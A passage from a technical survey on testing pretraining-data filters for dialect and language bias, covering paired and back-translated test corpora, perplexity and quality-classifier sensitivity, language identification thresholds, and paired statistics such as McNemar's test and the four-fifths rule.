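*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* also introduces REAL-AAE, a corpus of 17,479 tweets, far more than the 2020 pairs. The researchers took tweets of at least ten words from an existing collection of African American English and used Google's Gemini to translate each one into Standard American English and back. Each entry contains the original $a$, the Standard American English version $s$ and the back-translation $a'$.

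Three native speakers on the research team checked 2,000 entries. The paper reports that all three gave the same answer about whether the meaning had stayed the same 91.3% of the time, which is not the share of translations they considered accurate. An automatic check gave an average similarity of 0.95, but it compared the original with the back-translation, so it didn't test the Standard American English version directly.

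The back-translation provides a useful control. If a filter's decision changes between $a$ and $a'$, something other than the intended change of dialect has affected it. The tester can exclude those entries and measure how often the filter treats the remaining originals and translations alike:

$$P\big(f(a)=f(s) \mid f(a)=f(a')\big)$$

The researchers applied this measure to language models labelling tweets as positive, negative or neutral, using only entries whose back-translations the native speakers considered natural. Gemma-3, the most consistent of the six models, gave both texts the same label in 84.9% of all original–translation pairs and 86.6% of the restricted set. Llama-3.1-70B, the least consistent, did so in 46.8% and 52.5%. Translation errors that remained after back-translation therefore explain only a small part of the disagreement.

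The back-translation control can miss changes that Gemini makes when it translates a tweet into Standard American English and reverses when it translates the tweet back. For example, if Gemini tidies the punctuation and then restores the casual style, the original and the back-translation will look alike, and a filter that reacts only to punctuation will seem to react to dialect. REAL-AAE could therefore share the paired tweets' main weakness, so testers should compare punctuation and swear words across the versions.

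Wikipedia has articles in German dialects, which can be used to keep formality more even when the dialect changes. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) used 50 articles in each of seven dialects, paired with standard German translations that GPT-4o produced and a native speaker corrected. Both versions are encyclopedia articles, so they differ less in genre than a tweet and its formal rewrite. All ten language models tested associated the dialect writers with negative traits, such as being uneducated. The study tested judgements about writers, but someone could run the same 350 pairs through a German data filter.

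### Checking meaning and measuring length

Reading every pair is slow, so researchers often compare embeddings of the two texts. If $x$ and $y$ are the lists of numbers that represent them, their cosine similarity is

$$\text{sim}(x,y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

Texts with similar content should score close to 1. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) used this measure on Multi-VALUE conversions and the paired tweets. The Multi-VALUE pairs scored above 0.98 in all five dialects, and the tweets and their human rewrites averaged 0.92. Unrelated documents averaged 0.41.

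Those scores make it unlikely that the versions are about completely different things, but they are weaker evidence that the meaning is identical. Elle also compared the Standard American English tweets with randomly damaged copies. The table gives the similarity and perplexity ratio for each change. The perplexity ratio is the perplexity of the changed text divided by that of the Standard American English version.

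| Version compared with the Standard American English tweet | Similarity | Perplexity ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original in African American English | 0.92 | 2.89 |
| 5% of characters replaced at random | 0.956 | 2.33 |
| Random characters inserted at a rate of 5% | 0.951 | 3.74 |
| 15% of characters deleted | 0.840 | 9.64 |

Text with random wrong letters scored higher than the human rewrites. The score therefore partly reflects how much of the wording changed. This also helps explain why the rule-made pairs scored so high, since Multi-VALUE leaves most words unchanged. A rewrite that drops a single "not" could score above 0.98 and still reverse the meaning. Testers can use low scores to discard bad pairs, but they still need a reader to check the pairs that score high.

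The perplexity ratios are more worrying for data filters. If the Standard American English version of a text had a perplexity of 20, a ratio of 2.89 would put the dialect version at about 58. A perplexity filter with a limit between those values would accept the standard version and reject the dialect version. The ratio is also higher than the one for text with 5% of its characters replaced, so a limit strict enough to remove such garbled text could also remove a lot of African American English.

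The size of the effect depends on how the pairs were made. The tweets' ratio also reflects changes in punctuation and formality. The Multi-VALUE pairs change only grammar and have a ratio of 3.13, but unnatural conversions may have raised it. In a third dataset, speakers of African American English rewrote reasoning problems, and the ratio was 1.65. All three figures come from modern language models. Many perplexity filters use much simpler models, so a tester would need to remeasure the ratio with the filter's own model.

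Differences in token length were smaller. Elle found that the African American English tweets used an average of 0.07 more tokens per word than their rewrites. The 70 extra tokens this would add to a 1,000-word page would rarely decide whether it met a length limit. In the rule-made pairs, Appalachian, African American and Chicano English needed more tokens than Standard American English, while Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer. The order was the same for all seven tokenisers.

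Dialects of other languages vary in the same way. *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (2026) gives these averages for matching standard and dialect texts:

| Language | Tokens per word, standard | Tokens per word, dialect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German | 1.78 | 1.88 |
| Italian | 1.82 | 2.14 |
| Arabic | 5.43 | 5.46 |

The Arabic figures hardly differ because the tokeniser already splits standard Arabic into pieces of about one character. But a 1,000-word page in Italian dialect would have 320 more tokens than its standard version, enough to matter for some limits.

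In Elle's test, Indian English used fewer tokens than Standard American English but had four times the perplexity, so token length and perplexity don't always rise together. When Elle had nine models read text one character at a time, their predictions of the next character were still less certain for the African American English version in 93% of pairs. Changing the tokeniser alone would therefore probably not fix a perplexity filter.

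### Toxicity judgements across dialects

An earlier study, *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024), comes closer to testing a toxicity filter. It took statements that people had already rated for toxicity and produced versions in 60 language varieties, mostly by machine translation or automatic conversion. Multi-VALUE generated the ten English dialects. Three small language models then graded each version from 1 to 5 against written criteria.

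When the researchers grouped the scores into three levels, Aya-23 matched the human ratings on 61.2% of the Standard English statements and 57.1% of the African American English ones. A model based on Mistral NeMo matched them on 63.5% and 59.4%. All three models were most accurate on Standard English.

Faisal and colleagues summarise the differences with a dialect consistency score. If $A$ is a model's accuracy on the standard variety and $A_i$ its accuracy on dialect $i$, the score for $m$ dialects is

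$$1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}|A - A_i|$$

The average consistency score across the three models was 96.2%, but the formula compares total accuracy in each variety instead of the two judgements on each statement. If a model is right about 60 of 100 statements in both varieties, but not the same 60, its judgement could change on as many as 80 statements while its consistency score stayed at 100%. The 4.1-point drop in accuracy for African American English means at least 4.1% of the judgements changed, and the true share could be much higher.

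The accuracy figures also don't show whether the models rated the dialect versions as more or less toxic. Only higher toxicity ratings would cause a filter to discard extra dialect text. The prompt also included a notice that the statements were in various dialects and a question about whether the dialect had affected the models' judgement. Most data filters get no such warning, so they could behave differently.

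Newer tests by Elle of ten reward models, which score chatbots' answers during training, had more mixed results. Eight of the ten gave different average scores to reasoning problems in Standard American English and the same problems in African American English. The differences were small, and their direction depended on the task. The models tended to score Standard American English higher in programming problems and African American English higher in planning problems. A tester who used documents on only one topic could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about which variety a reward model generally scores higher.

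### Quality classifiers and Wikipedia style

The clearest paired test of real quality classifiers changed style rather than dialect. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, took 100,000 random documents from FineWeb, the web corpus from which FineWeb-Edu was selected. They used the language model Qwen 2.5 72B to rewrite each document in the style of Wikipedia, instructing it to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing, and stay within 10% of the original length.

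They then ran both versions through three small classifiers that developers use to select educational text. Each classifier was trained to reproduce a large language model's grades, which range from 0 to 5. The last column shows the share of documents that scored 2 or lower before the rewrite but passed a threshold of 3 after it.

| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Newly accepted |
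| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% or 7% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper reports about 7% for FineWeb-Edu in the abstract and 6% in the main text. Either is a substantial effect, since the average document scores far below 3 and the classifier rejects most pages. Both percentages count only documents that went from rejected to accepted, so the full flip rate is higher if any went the other way.

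One of the documents was a customer's review of a chocolate and rose tea. The rewrite replaced "I" with "a user", added a heading and described the brewing process in formal prose. FineWeb-Edu's score for it rose from 0.52 to 2.76, just below the threshold, although a schoolchild would learn no more from the new version. The score for a lesson plan about binary code, which was already 4.17, hardly changed.

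In a separate test with 20,000 documents from each of 26 topics, the rewritten versions had higher average scores in every topic. Part of the problem seems to come from the grades that the classifiers learned to copy. When students graded 100 documents using FineWeb-Edu's criteria, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's. However, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose those documents from those whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the difference may be smaller for ordinary pages.

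Some sensitivity to style is intentional. FineWeb-Edu's criteria mention coherence, organisation and a clear writing style, so a rewrite that makes a confusing page easier to follow should score somewhat higher. Qwen may also have removed clutter or corrected errors. The experiment had no control in which Qwen tidied each document but kept its original style, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from Wikipedia's style and how much from general tidying.

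Nor does the experiment show group bias by itself. It compares two styles, and people from any group can write in either. For the reaction to produce a gap between groups, one group's pages would have to use the favoured style more often. Suppose that style adds 6 percentage points to a page's chance of acceptance. If 30% of one group's pages use it and 10% of another's do, style alone creates a gap of

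$$(0.30 - 0.10) \times 6 = 1.2 \text{ points}$$

If both groups use the style equally often, it creates no gap, however strongly the classifier reacts.

A test for dialect bias would have to vary dialect and style separately. For example, a tester could write a casual post and an encyclopedia-style article, each in African American English and Standard American English, and compare the dialects within each style. If the classifier accepted the Standard American English article but rejected the African American English one, and both had the same facts, layout and formality, dialect would be a much more likely cause than style.

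## Can the same document be compared across languages?

A dialect rewrite of an English page is still in English, so every rule in an English pipeline should treat the two versions alike. But the pipeline's language identifier should reject a German translation, and an invariance test of the whole pipeline would count that correct rejection as a flip.

There are two ways around this. If one classifier scores text in every language, the tester can leave out the identifier and apply the invariance relation to the later rules only. If each language has its own limits, the relation has to compare outcomes. The German version should enter the German part of the corpus exactly when the English version enters the English part. For a score $s$, a translation $T(x)$ and thresholds $\tau_{en}$ and $\tau_{de}$, this means

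$$s(T(x)) \ge \tau_{de} \iff s(x) \ge \tau_{en}$$

The language identifier needs its own test, which is easier than most because the tester already knows the right answer. For example, the identifier should label a German translation as German.

### What else a translation changes

Some rules don't work outside English. Thai, for example, normally has no full stops and no spaces between words. C4's end-of-line punctuation rule would delete almost every line of a Thai version of the blog post about moving house, and a program that counts words by looking for spaces might find fewer than 50 words in the post. *propella-1* also notes that limits on word length make no sense in languages without spaces. These flips are faults in the filter, but they don't show how it rates Thai writing, so the tester should record which rule caused each one.

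In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) automatically adapted filtering rules for a corpus of over 1,000 languages. They gave each language a program for splitting text into words, borrowing one from the closest related language if necessary. For the Gopher quality rules, they measured the share of English text each limit removed, then chose the limit that removed the same share in the other language, usually measured on its Wikipedia. This equalises removal rates on a reference collection, but the same document can still pass in one language and fail in another.

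One of the Gopher rules requires a page to contain at least two common words, such as "the". Penedo and colleagues built a list of common words for each language and found that some lists contained many English words, because the Wikipedias they came from included a lot of English. With an uncorrected list, a good translation could fail the rule because it contained no English.

The translator can also improve or damage the text. In *MuRating*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) instructed GPT-4o to write natural prose with correct grammar. This could tidy a badly written page enough for a quality filter to accept the translation. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) told their translation model to keep the original's style, line breaks and even typing errors, which is better for a test.

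For each language in Chen and colleagues' study, professional translators rated 50 of GPT-4o's translations on a five-point scale, where a 3 means significant errors such as omissions or mistranslated key terms. Most languages averaged above 4. Japanese and Thai were lower but still above 3.5.

### Separating translation from language

Suppose an English page scores 3.4, its German translation scores 2.6, and the threshold is 3 in both languages. The classifier could be penalising German or the slightly stiff prose that translators often produce. To find out, the tester can translate the German version back into English, much as REAL-AAE did with dialect.

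| Version | Language | Number of translations | Invented score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | English | 0 | 3.4 |
| Back-translation | English | 2 | 3.1 |
| German version | German | 1 | 2.6 |

The original and the back-translation are both in English, so the 0.3-point difference between their scores comes from translation. If each translation lowered the score by 0.15 points, translation accounts for 0.15 of the German version's 0.8-point drop and language for 0.65. If the first translation caused the whole 0.3-point difference, translation accounts for 0.3 and language for 0.5. Either way, language accounts for most of the drop. But if the back-translation had scored 2.8, translation alone could explain the flip.

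As with dialect, translating the text back can hide mistakes in the first translation. A translator might turn "a piece of cake" into a literal German phrase about cake, which doesn't mean "easy" in German, and then turn it back into perfect English. The tester would then mistake an effect of the bad translation for an effect of the language.

It therefore helps to run the test in the other direction too, starting from pages written in German. Let $\lambda$ be the number of points a page loses for being in German, and $c$ the number it loses for being a translation. The changes in score are then

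$$\text{English to German: } -\lambda - c \qquad\qquad \text{German to English: } \lambda - c$$

If the first change is −0.8 and the second is +0.4, then $\lambda$ is 0.6 and $c$ is 0.2. The calculation assumes that translation lowers the score by the same amount in both directions, which may not be true. In early trials, Sabolčec and colleagues found that their models translated into English better than out of it.

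German seed documents also have the advantage of covering the subjects German speakers write about, whereas a test based only on translated English pages shows how a filter treats German text on subjects such as American recipes and English football.

### How classifiers score translated documents

*Judging Quality Across Languages* (Ali, Brack and colleagues, 2025) in effect provides a ready-made set of language swaps. Fifteen people scored 511 English documents using FineWeb-Edu's criteria, and each document received three scores. DeepL or GPT-4o then translated the documents into 35 European languages. For each language, the researchers measured how closely a model's ranking of the translations matched the human ranking of the originals.

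Most of the large language models that Ali and colleagues tested did about equally well in every language. The small classifiers trained to copy them, which a developer would run on billions of pages, did noticeably worse in Irish, Maltese and Basque. This drop is more likely due to the classifiers than to poor translation. Although GPT-4o rather than DeepL translated the text into these three languages, the large models showed no comparable drop on the same translations. Ali and colleagues suggest that the embedding model underneath the classifiers was trained on too little text in these languages.

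Rankings can hide a penalty that applies to a whole language. If a classifier took one point off every Maltese document, the ranking would stay the same, but a document that scored 3.5 in English would drop below a threshold of 3 in Maltese. To detect this, a tester would have to compare the scores themselves, which is possible because Ali and colleagues released the translated documents.

Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the same documents in Arabic and Spanish from 1 to 10 and averaged 20 ratings for each version. Although they instructed the model to ignore the language, the ratings often differed between the two versions, especially between 3 and 6. Ratings for the best and worst documents were more stable. A filter threshold in the middle of the scale would therefore produce the most cases where one version is kept and the other is removed.

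When GPT-4o instead chose the better of two documents in the same language, its choices were almost the same in Arabic and Spanish. Chen and colleagues conclude that comparisons are more reliable than scores for training a multilingual classifier. However, this experiment couldn't have detected a penalty applied equally to all Arabic text, because it would cancel out when both documents are in Arabic.

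### Using the relation as a training target

The invariance relation can also serve as a training goal. To train their classifier, Chen and colleagues included 75,000 pairs in which both documents were translations of the same text. For each pair, the training target was a 50% chance that either version was better. If $d$ is the difference between the two scores and $\sigma$ is the function that converts it into a probability, the penalty is

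$$-\log \sigma(d) - \log \sigma(-d)$$

This is smallest when $d=0$, so training pushes the two scores together. The resulting classifier scored translated documents more consistently than one trained without such pairs. But it judged stories and creative writing poorly, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the English classifiers that supplied their quality labels.

Sabolčec and colleagues used a simpler method:

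1. They took a random 0.1% of the pages in FineWeb2's 100 largest languages, about 5 million pages.
2. The language model Qwen3-32B translated each page into English.
3. An existing English classifier, either FineWeb-Edu's or DCLM's, scored the translation.
4. They trained a small network to predict that score from the page in its original language, adding about a million English pages to the training set.

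For the FineWeb-Edu version, training minimised the average of

$$|s_{new}(x) - s_{en}(T(x))|$$

where $s_{new}$ is the new classifier's score and $s_{en}$ the English classifier's. This is almost the same quantity that a tester would compare with a tolerance $\varepsilon$ in a language-swap test.

A low flip rate would therefore show that the training had worked, but not that the classifier was fair. FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored the casual tea review much lower than its Wikipedia-style rewrite. If an Italian review translates into similarly casual English, the new classifier learns to give it a low score too. According to *propella-1*, FineWeb-Edu's filter also favours education, history and science over entertainment, business and travel. The new classifier learns to apply those preferences in a hundred languages, and a language-swap test can't detect them because they affect both versions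 equally.

Sabolčec and colleagues checked whether this harms a model's knowledge of particular regions. They compared their FineWeb-Edu version with a classifier from *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), which was trained on examples of good text in each language. They also tested a version of their own classifier trained only on English pages. For each classifier, they trained language models on the top 10% of pages and tested them on INCLUDE, which covers regional knowledge, and CulturalBench, which covers cultural knowledge. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

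| Test | Classifier trained on native examples | Adapted from English | Adapted, English pages only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INCLUDE, Chinese | 35.8 | 33.6 | 35.4 |
| INCLUDE, Japanese | 34.5 | 36.5 | 34.5 |
| INCLUDE, French | 39.4 | 41.5 | 37.7 |
| INCLUDE, Portuguese | 31.4 | 32.3 | 33.4 |
| INCLUDE, average | 35.3 | 36.0 | 35.3 |
| CulturalBench, China | 54.2 | 57.6 | 52.5 |
| CulturalBench, Japan | 79.2 | 71.7 | 73.6 |
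| CulturalBench, France | 64.3 | 57.1 | 57.1 |
| CulturalBench, Brazil | 36.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 |
| CulturalBench, all countries | 61.4 | 61.6 | 59.3 |

On average, the adapted classifier did as well as the native one. The results for individual countries are mixed, but they probably rest on very few questions. All the Japanese CulturalBench scores are multiples of 1/53, and all the Brazilian ones are multiples of 1/25. If there were 53 Japanese questions and 25 Brazilian ones, the gap is four questions for Japan and one for Brazil.

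Sabolčec and colleagues conclude that their method adds no regional or cultural bias, provided that the English classifier and the embedding model are unbiased. Their experiment doesn't test that condition. They call FineWeb-Edu's criteria culture-neutral, but pages score higher under those criteria if they fit school curricula, which differ between countries. The comparison could also miss a bias that both classifiers share. If both rejected most pages about local customs, the two sets of language models would score about the same.

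### Can one threshold serve every language?

The adapted classifier gives lower scores to pages in languages missing from its training data, though it still separates encyclopedia-style articles from ordinary web pages in those languages. A single threshold for all languages would therefore reject more pages in the missing ones. Sabolčec and colleagues avoided this by keeping the top 10% of pages in each language.

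*propella-1* also argues for separate thresholds for each language. Its model annotated FineWeb2 pages in German, Spanish, French, Italian, Swedish and Finnish, which had all gone through the same pipeline. The languages differed most in commercial bias and information density, and less in educational value. The paper attributes the differences mainly to what people publish in each language, and concludes that one threshold could be too strict for some languages and too lenient for others.

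That conclusion doesn't follow from the annotations alone. A single threshold that rejects more Swedish pages is working as intended if those pages contain more advertising, but the threshold for Swedish should be lower if the model gives lower scores to Swedish pages of the same quality. *propella-1* acknowledges that its samples may be too small to show whether the model's reliability varies by language.

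Translated pairs can help to distinguish these cases. The tester can choose the German threshold so that translated pages pass as often as their English originals:

$$P(s(T(x)) \ge \tau_{de}) = P(s(x) \ge \tau_{en})$$

Suppose German versions of documents score 0.4 points lower than the English versions after correcting for translation effects. Lowering the German threshold from 3 to 2.6 would remove that penalty. If 10% of English web pages then pass but only 6% of German ones do, the remaining gap probably comes from differences between the pages themselves. Keeping the top 10% of pages in each language would lower the German threshold further and let in pages whose English versions would fail. A developer might still want that in order to collect enough German text, but the filter would no longer treat equivalent documents equally.

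Language identifiers also need separate thresholds because the best confidence level for selecting training data varies by language. Penedo and colleagues trained small models on data selected at different confidence levels and compared their benchmark scores. Arabic and Russian models did best with thresholds above 0.8. Swahili models did best at around 0.3, which still removed almost 65% of the pages labelled Swahili, and a threshold of 0.8 would have removed far more.

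Even one threshold per language may be too coarse, since people in France, Senegal and Quebec all write in French. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) used web addresses to assign regions to documents in FineWeb and FineWeb2, but could label only 25.6% of the 30.9 billion. Even among the highest-confidence labels, only 41% matched the region declared in the page's code, in a sample of pages that declared one. Such labels can help an auditor find regions that a filter treats differently, but they are too unreliable for setting a threshold for each region.

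### Related and mixed languages

Language identifiers score much higher on clean text than on web pages. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) asked speakers of many languages to label lines of web text, then tested eight identifiers on 109 language varieties. GlotLID, the identifier behind FineWeb2, had an average F1 score of 96.5 on a set of professional translations but 68.6 on the web text, counting only the languages it covers. The true score on web text may be lower, because the researchers found the text with existing identifiers and so missed pages that none of them recognised.

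Closely related languages cause many of the errors. *CHALIS* (2026) gives the example "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem"), which is correct in both Czech and Slovak, so a tester should accept either label for a sentence like that. Native speakers also disagree about where one language or dialect ends and another begins. In CommonLID, 2,043 lines had received two different labels, and for 1,218 of them both labels were varieties of Arabic.

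A good average score can hide these mistakes, so *OpenLID-v3* (2026) recommends separate tests for groups of similar languages. The share of wrong pages in a corpus also depends on the relative sizes of the languages. Suppose the web has 1,000 pages in a small language and a million in a larger relative. An identifier recognises 90% of the small language's pages and mislabels 1% of the larger language's pages as the small one. It will put 900 correct pages and 10,000 wrong ones in the small language's corpus, so 92% of that corpus will be in the wrong language. On a test set with equal numbers of pages in each language, the same identifier would be wrong about only 1% of the pages it assigned to the small language.

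Penedo and colleagues report contamination of over 90% in some real corpora. For the affected languages, they kept only pages that contained at least one word typical of the language or whose web address suggested that language. This improved precision, but it can remove short, genuine pages that contain none of those words.

Much of the training text for smaller languages is religious, which makes everyday writing harder to recognise. In 70% of FineWeb2's language-script pairs, most documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A tester could translate both a Bible passage and the blog post about moving house into one of these languages. If the language identifier recognised only the Bible passage, subject or style would be a likely cause. The tester shouldn't first use an identifier to discard bad translations, as Ali and colleagues did with GPT-4o's output, because that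 could remove the failures the test is meant to find.

Language filters can exclude pages that mix languages even when the identifier recognizes both languages well. Suppose a blogger switches between English and Spanish, and the identifiers give the page a probability of 0.5 for each. If the Spanish threshold is 0.8, the page fails both that and FineWeb's English threshold of 0.65, so neither corpus includes it. CommonLID can't measure this loss well because it lists lines without a dominant language once under each label, so an identifier that gives a single answer is always wrong about at least one copy.

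A better test would use three versions of the same page: one in English, one in Spanish, and one that switches between them. If both single-language versions pass, the mixed version should enter at least one of the two corpora.

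## How are test cases chosen and differences in acceptance measured?

One well-made pair, such as the English and Spanish versions of a blog post, can expose a fault in a filter. Measuring how often the fault occurs takes hundreds or thousands of pairs, and the result depends on which documents the tester starts from.

### Choosing seed documents

To estimate how much a filter's reaction to a group feature changes a training set, the tester should draw seed documents at random from the pages that reach the filter and contain the feature. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) shows how far an unrepresentative sample can mislead. The researchers had a language model label forum comments as toxic or harmless, then divided the comments among 20 simulated auditors, each of whom calculated the gap between two groups. When every auditor's comments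 resembled the whole collection, the middle 90% of the estimates covered a range of 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the auditors held very different mixtures of comments, the range was 1.81 and many estimates had the wrong sign. These comments were unaltered, but the same problem applies to counterfactual pairs if a swap has a larger effect in some kinds of document than in others.

Random sampling finds faults slowly, because most pages score far from the threshold and a word swap won't move them across it. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) observed a similar pattern in a language model that made medical decisions about 16 invented patients. They ran each case ten times unchanged, and all the disagreement between runs came from 21 of the 96 combinations of patient and decision.

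A tester can find more flips with fewer seeds by choosing seeds near the threshold. Suppose a quality classifier accepts pages that score at least 0.50, and a swap lowers every score by 0.05. If 10% of all pages score between 0.45 and 0.55, spread evenly, then the swap will flip 5% of random seeds from accepted to rejected, compared with 50% of seeds from that band. Finding 20 flips takes about 400 random seeds but only about 40 from the band. However, the 50% figure can't be used to estimate the effect on the corpus, because it is ten times too high.

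The tester can correct this by sampling several score bands and weighting each one by its share of the corpus. If band $h$ holds a share $W_h$ of the pages and has a flip rate $r_h$, the overall flip rate is

$$\sum_h W_h\, r_h = 0.10 \times 50\% + 0.90 \times 0\% = 5\%$$

The tester still needs some seeds from outside the band, because a filter that reacted to "gay" as strongly as Garg and colleagues' toxicity model did could reverse its decision on pages with almost any score.

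Taking seeds from a finished corpus causes a different error, because the filter has already accepted all of them and an edit can only change its decision from accept to reject. If the originals all say "straight" and the edited versions say "lesbian", even a filter that reacts randomly to any edit will appear biased against lesbians. The tester can avoid this by drawing seeds from the unfiltered pool and starting half the pairs from each group's documents.

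### The coverage table and the catalogue of edits

Even a random sample may contain too few documents of some kinds. If most seeds are news articles, the test could miss a fault that affects only short forum posts. A coverage table shows the number of valid pairs for every combination of filter rule, group attribute, genre and length.

Five rules, six attributes, four genres and three length bands make 360 cells. The tester can run each pair through all five rules, so 7,200 pairs would fill the table, with 100 for each of the 72 combinations of attribute, genre and length. Some cells can be skipped. For instance, a swap that keeps the word count the same can't affect a length limit, so the tester should mark that cell "not applicable" instead of counting 100 guaranteed passes. Filling rare cells on purpose makes the sample unrepresentative, so an estimate for the whole corpus needs weights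 like those for the score bands.

The edits need similar record-keeping. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for testing language models that grade other models' answers, a task similar to applying a filter with written criteria. The tool's catalogue has 16 edits that should leave the grade unchanged, such as a paraphrase or a consistent change of names, and seven that should lower it, such as inserting an unsupported claim. Each entry specifies which text to change, when the edit applies, how to make it, how to check it and what should happen to the grade.

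Whether an edit is harmless depends on the grading criteria. In one demonstration, the tool's planning model left out edits that make an answer longer or shorter, because the criteria rewarded depth. Someone testing a filter for educational value would similarly have to decide whether removing an example from a lesson is harmless.

When a language model writes the edited versions, a separate model checks them, and the tool discards any that fail before the grader runs. The results can still depend on which model wrote the edits. When Hassell and colleagues switched to a different editing model, the share of harmless edits that changed a verdict moved by an average of only 0.5 percentage points, but the share of damaging edits that the graders detected moved by 7.5. People should therefore check a random sample of pairs from each part of the coverage table, and the tester should publish the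 share they found valid.

Readers who check only the documents can miss differences in the rest of the input, such as the prompt. In a pilot with four patients, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that a decision about controlled drugs changed in three cases when the patient was described as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes. They later discovered that they had also reworded the prompt for the reference version, so the versions differed in more than the patient's description. A simple program can catch this kind of mistake by listing every difference between the complete inputs.

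The tester should rerun all the pairs whenever a rule, threshold, word list or classifier changes. If the filter uses a hosted model, the tester should also rerun them regularly, because the supplier can update the model without changing its name. Using the same pairs each time makes the results comparable. But developers who keep adjusting a filter until it passes those pairs may do little to reduce its bias on other text, so each rerun should also include some pairs made from new seeds.

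### Two thousand pairs

Here is an invented result for 2,000 valid pairs from a random sample of seeds. In each pair, version A mentions one group and version B mentions another. Half of the seeds were originally version A.

| | B accepted | B rejected | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A accepted | 1,200 | 150 | 1,350 |
| A rejected | 90 | 560 | 650 |
| Total | 1,290 | 710 | 2,000 |

The filter accepts 67.5% of the A versions and 64.5% of the B versions. The 3-point gap is the average effect of the swap. The flip rate is $(150+90)/2000 = 12\%$.

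To find out whether chance could explain the gap, the tester can use McNemar's test, which looks only at the pairs that flipped. If the swap had no overall effect, a flip would be equally likely to favour A or B, like the toss of a coin. With $b$ pairs accepted only in version A and $c$ accepted only in version B, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{150-90}{\sqrt{240}} \approx 3.9$$

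A fair coin tossed 240 times would give a split at least this uneven only about once in 10,000 attempts, so chance is a poor explanation.

The size of the gap matters as well, and a 95% confidence interval gives a plausible range for it. With $N$ pairs, the usual approximation is

$$\frac{b-c}{N} \pm \frac{1.96}{N}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}} = 3.0 \pm 1.5 \text{ points}$$

The swap therefore costs the B versions somewhere between 1.5 and 4.5 points. A tester who ignored the pairing and treated the versions as 4,000 unrelated documents would get an interval of 0.1 to 5.9 points, nearly twice as wide. (The formula fails when no pair flips, because the interval then has zero width.)

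How many pairs a test needs depends on the flip rate $\psi$ and the smallest gap $\Delta$ that the tester wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{7.9\,\psi}{\Delta^2}$$

With a flip rate of 12%, detecting a 3-point gap takes about 1,050 pairs and detecting a 1-point gap takes about 9,500. The flip rate in this formula has to come from a reasonably large trial. Bellibatlu and colleagues' estimate of the number of cases needed to expect 25 flips rose from 184 to 289 when they based it on 16 patients instead of four.

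McNemar's test has several versions, which can give different results when there are few flips. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five of them in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs and no real difference. A test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm in about 5% of such cases, but the "exact" version's false alarm rate never exceeded 3.7%, so it also misses more real differences. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. In one of their medical examples, seven patients changed in one direction and one in the other. The exact p-value was 0.070 and the mid-p value was 0.039, so only the mid-p result was significant at the usual 5% level.

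Bellibatlu and colleagues still recommend the exact version. The choice makes little difference with 240 flips, but it could determine whether the tester reports a fault in a cell of the coverage table with only eight flips.

### The four-fifths rule

A well-known benchmark from US employment guidance would not flag this result. In guidelines that date from 1978, the EEOC (2024), the US agency that enforces laws against discrimination at work, generally treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. For the 2,000 pairs, the ratio is

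$$\frac{64.5}{67.5} \approx 0.96$$

The B versions would fail only if their pass rate dropped below 54%. The ratio shows that the gap is small compared with the pass rates, which is compatible with the clear result from McNemar's test that chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

Even in employment, differences small enough to meet the rule can count as adverse impact under the EEOC's text if they are significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and larger ones may not count if they rest on small numbers. Under the same text, the agencies will usually examine the separate steps of a hiring process only if the process as a whole shows adverse impact. That approach would be risky for a filter, because biases in its separate rules can hide one another or add up.

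The ratio is less informative for lenient filters. If a filter accepts 98% of the A versions and 90% of the B versions, the ratio is 0.92, although the filter rejects B versions five times as often. For a strict filter, the ratio can be more informative than the gap. If the pass rates are 2.0% and 1.5%, the gap is only half a percentage point, but the ratio is 0.75, so the swap removes a quarter of the text that would otherwise get in.

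The 80% rule may soon disappear from the guidelines. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that on October 16, 2026, the EEOC submitted for White House review a rule that would withdraw the guidelines' interpretive parts, probably including the 80% rule. The guidelines concern decisions about workers, so they never applied to document filtering. Developers who borrow the 80% figure should explain why it suits their filter.

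### Comparing flips with control edits

A flip rate of 12% doesn't measure how much of the instability is due to the group feature, because unrelated edits can also change a model's output. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested the language model DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions. Changing the patient's gender changed 14.9% of its answers, and paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so the first is not by itself evidence of gender bias.

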